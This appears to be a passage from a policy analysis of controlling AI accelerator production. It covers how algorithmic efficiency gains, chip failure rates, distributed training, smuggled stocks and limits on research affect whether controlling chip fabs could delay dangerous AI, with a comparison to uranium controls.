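Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, through better model designs, training methods and data. Barnett collects estimates of the yearly reduction, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The table shows how many accelerators as fast as the H100 a developer would need to match, in 100 days, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

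| Yearly fall in computation needed | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,070 |
| 10 times | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 | 29 |
| 60 times | 29,000 | 480 | 8 | 1, for only 13 days |

MIRI's draft agreement exempts groups of chips with less computing power than 16 H100s. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit within that exemption after almost seven years if the computation needed fell threefold each year, a little over three years if it fell tenfold, or less than two years if it fell 60-fold. Barnett thinks that if progress continued, controls based on computing power would probably become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

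The estimates differ mainly because researchers measure different things. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, the source of the figure of about three, measured how much computation successive models needed to predict the next word of a text equally well. The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, who in 2025 looked at how quickly later models matched the benchmark scores of earlier ones. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the stronger model's output without counting the computation that went into it. Scher's figure is therefore a better measure of how fast an ability spreads than of how fast the leading developer could advance on a fixed budget.

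Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which ability is measured. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, and estimates of training efficiency vary in the same way. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so researchers often have to estimate it. Some improvements help only in very large runs, so a developer confined to a small cluster would gain less from them. A 60-fold yearly gain seems unlikely to last three years, since a single accelerator could then train a model as good as today's largest.

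### What happens if production stops

The stock's effective capacity is its computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency:

effective capacity after t years = stock × [(1 − failure rate) × yearly efficiency gain]^t

Suppose that all production of accelerators stops, 20 percent of working chips fail each year, and training efficiency improves threefold a year. Each year the stock can do 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as much training as the year before. After three years it can do about 14 times as much as at the start, although about half the chips have failed. Without the efficiency gains, it could do only about half as much as at the start.

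| Chips that fail each year | Capacity after three years, no efficiency gains | With threefold gains a year | With tenfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.73 times | 20 times | 730 times |
| 20 percent | 0.51 times | 14 times | 510 times |
| 40 percent | 0.22 times | 6 times | 220 times |

Effective capacity would still grow after a production stop, but far less than without one. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective capacity would grow 7.8-fold a year, or about 475-fold in three years. With production stopped, it would grow 14-fold over the same period, leaving it 34 times smaller. That ratio would be the same at any rate of algorithmic progress, because efficiency gains multiply both totals equally.

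Faster progress shortens the delay from a production stop. With threefold gains, a frozen stock takes about seven years to reach the effective capacity that an uncontrolled industry would reach in three. With tenfold gains it takes 4.7 years, and with 60-fold gains 3.9.

The model's most important omission is that developers need chips to test new methods. With fewer chips, they would probably find improvements more slowly. This matters for the earlier guess that heavily restricting computing power could gain 15 to 30 years. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times today's effective capacity. At the rates above, an uncontrolled industry would reach that in 3.4 years and a frozen one in 7.9, a gain of less than five years. To gain 15 to 30 years, the yearly improvement in efficiency would have to slow from 3 times to between 1.5 and 1.8 times. A shortage of chips might slow research that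 much, but nobody has tested this.

The model also treats the world's chips as one pool, but they belong to many owners and are mostly in use, so no single developer could use more than a fraction of them. The model assumes a constant failure rate, although old chips probably fail more often than new ones. It also assumes that deliveries stop immediately. If the fabs finished the wafers they had already started, about three months' output, they would add roughly a quarter to the stock at its present rate of growth.

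### Distributed training and heavy use of existing models

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections between them. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. For example, a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds, an exchange after every step would make training take 17 times as long, while an exchange every 500 steps would add only about 3 percent.

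Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on such methods. If a developer used sites with 15 H100s each, just under the exemption threshold in MIRI's draft, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1,900 sites, and a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only 20. Connecting the sites would break the agreement, but inspectors at a fab could not detect it.

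Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, because each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model. They could also lower the exemption, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, or rely on intelligence agencies. He concedes that a lower exemption would make tracking more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

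Distributed training weakens control of data centres more than control of fabs. It makes the location of chips matter less and their total number matter more, without adding computing power. An authority over fabs could limit that total only by restricting the production of new chips.

Heavy use of finished models is harder to control, because it needs far fewer chips than training. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and 15 H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, so a cluster small enough for MIRI's exemption could run such a model.

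Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer. Barnett points out that if dangerous results required a great deal of this extra computation, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. However, Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, accounting for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

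A model that could do AI research would be the greatest danger to a production limit. Barnett argues that it could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without any large training run. Efficiency could then improve quickly even if no fab made another accelerator.

### What control of fabs adds to a wider agreement

Supporters of limits on AI do not expect control of fabs to work on its own. Both *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and Barnett's plan pair it with monitored data centres and limits on research.

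Existing chips would be easiest to register when large companies hold them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's public database of data centres covered an estimated 45 percent of deployed capacity in November 2026 (likely range 30 to 78 percent), up from an estimated 26 percent in March. Governments could require owners to report the rest.

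Smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in any register. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and enough for 23 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An authority over fabs could not find these chips, but it could make them hard to replace. If a fifth of them failed each year, about 340,000 would remain after three years. But if training efficiency tripled each year, those 340,000 could do 14 times as much as the original 660,000 could at the start, making the hidden stock more dangerous despite the failures.

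Control of fabs will therefore last only if research is limited too. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. These restrictions are the weakest part of the package, because a new training method gives inspectors nothing to count. Inspectors could track and regularly interview researchers, and so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit them in secret. But states may refuse access to classified programmes, researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and interviews wouldn't detect research done by AI systems.

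Without limits on research, control of fabs would delay dangerous systems by several years if the lower estimates of algorithmic progress are right, and by much less if the higher ones are. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on other measures, or if researchers used it to make AI safer.

### Why delay costs more than it does for uranium

If the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it will rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 to about 137 million in March 2028. If production stopped then and 20 percent of chips failed each year, the stock would take eight and a half years to shrink back to 20 million. With a larger stock, the 1.5 percent of chips that governments are expected to miss under Plan A would also amount to more computing power. In 2028 it would be two million H100-equivalents, enough for 70 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

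A late agreement on chips has an advantage over one on uranium because existing chips eventually wear out, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall threefold every year, as the computing needed to train a given model does, and governments hold nearly all weapons-grade material under guard.

States can also make weapons-grade uranium unusable in weapons by diluting it into reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes, about 18,000 significant quantities, for use in American power reactors. There is no equivalent process for accelerators. Disabling them destroys their commercial value, so governments would have to buy out the owners or monitor the chips for as long as they worked.

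A chip authority would begin with millions of accelerators already in private hands, whereas in 1946 the only weapons outside the proposed atomic authority's control were a handful of American bombs. Governments could slow the growth in untracked chips before they agree on who should own the fabs. Barnett recommends that they require new chips to report their location in order to function, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips.
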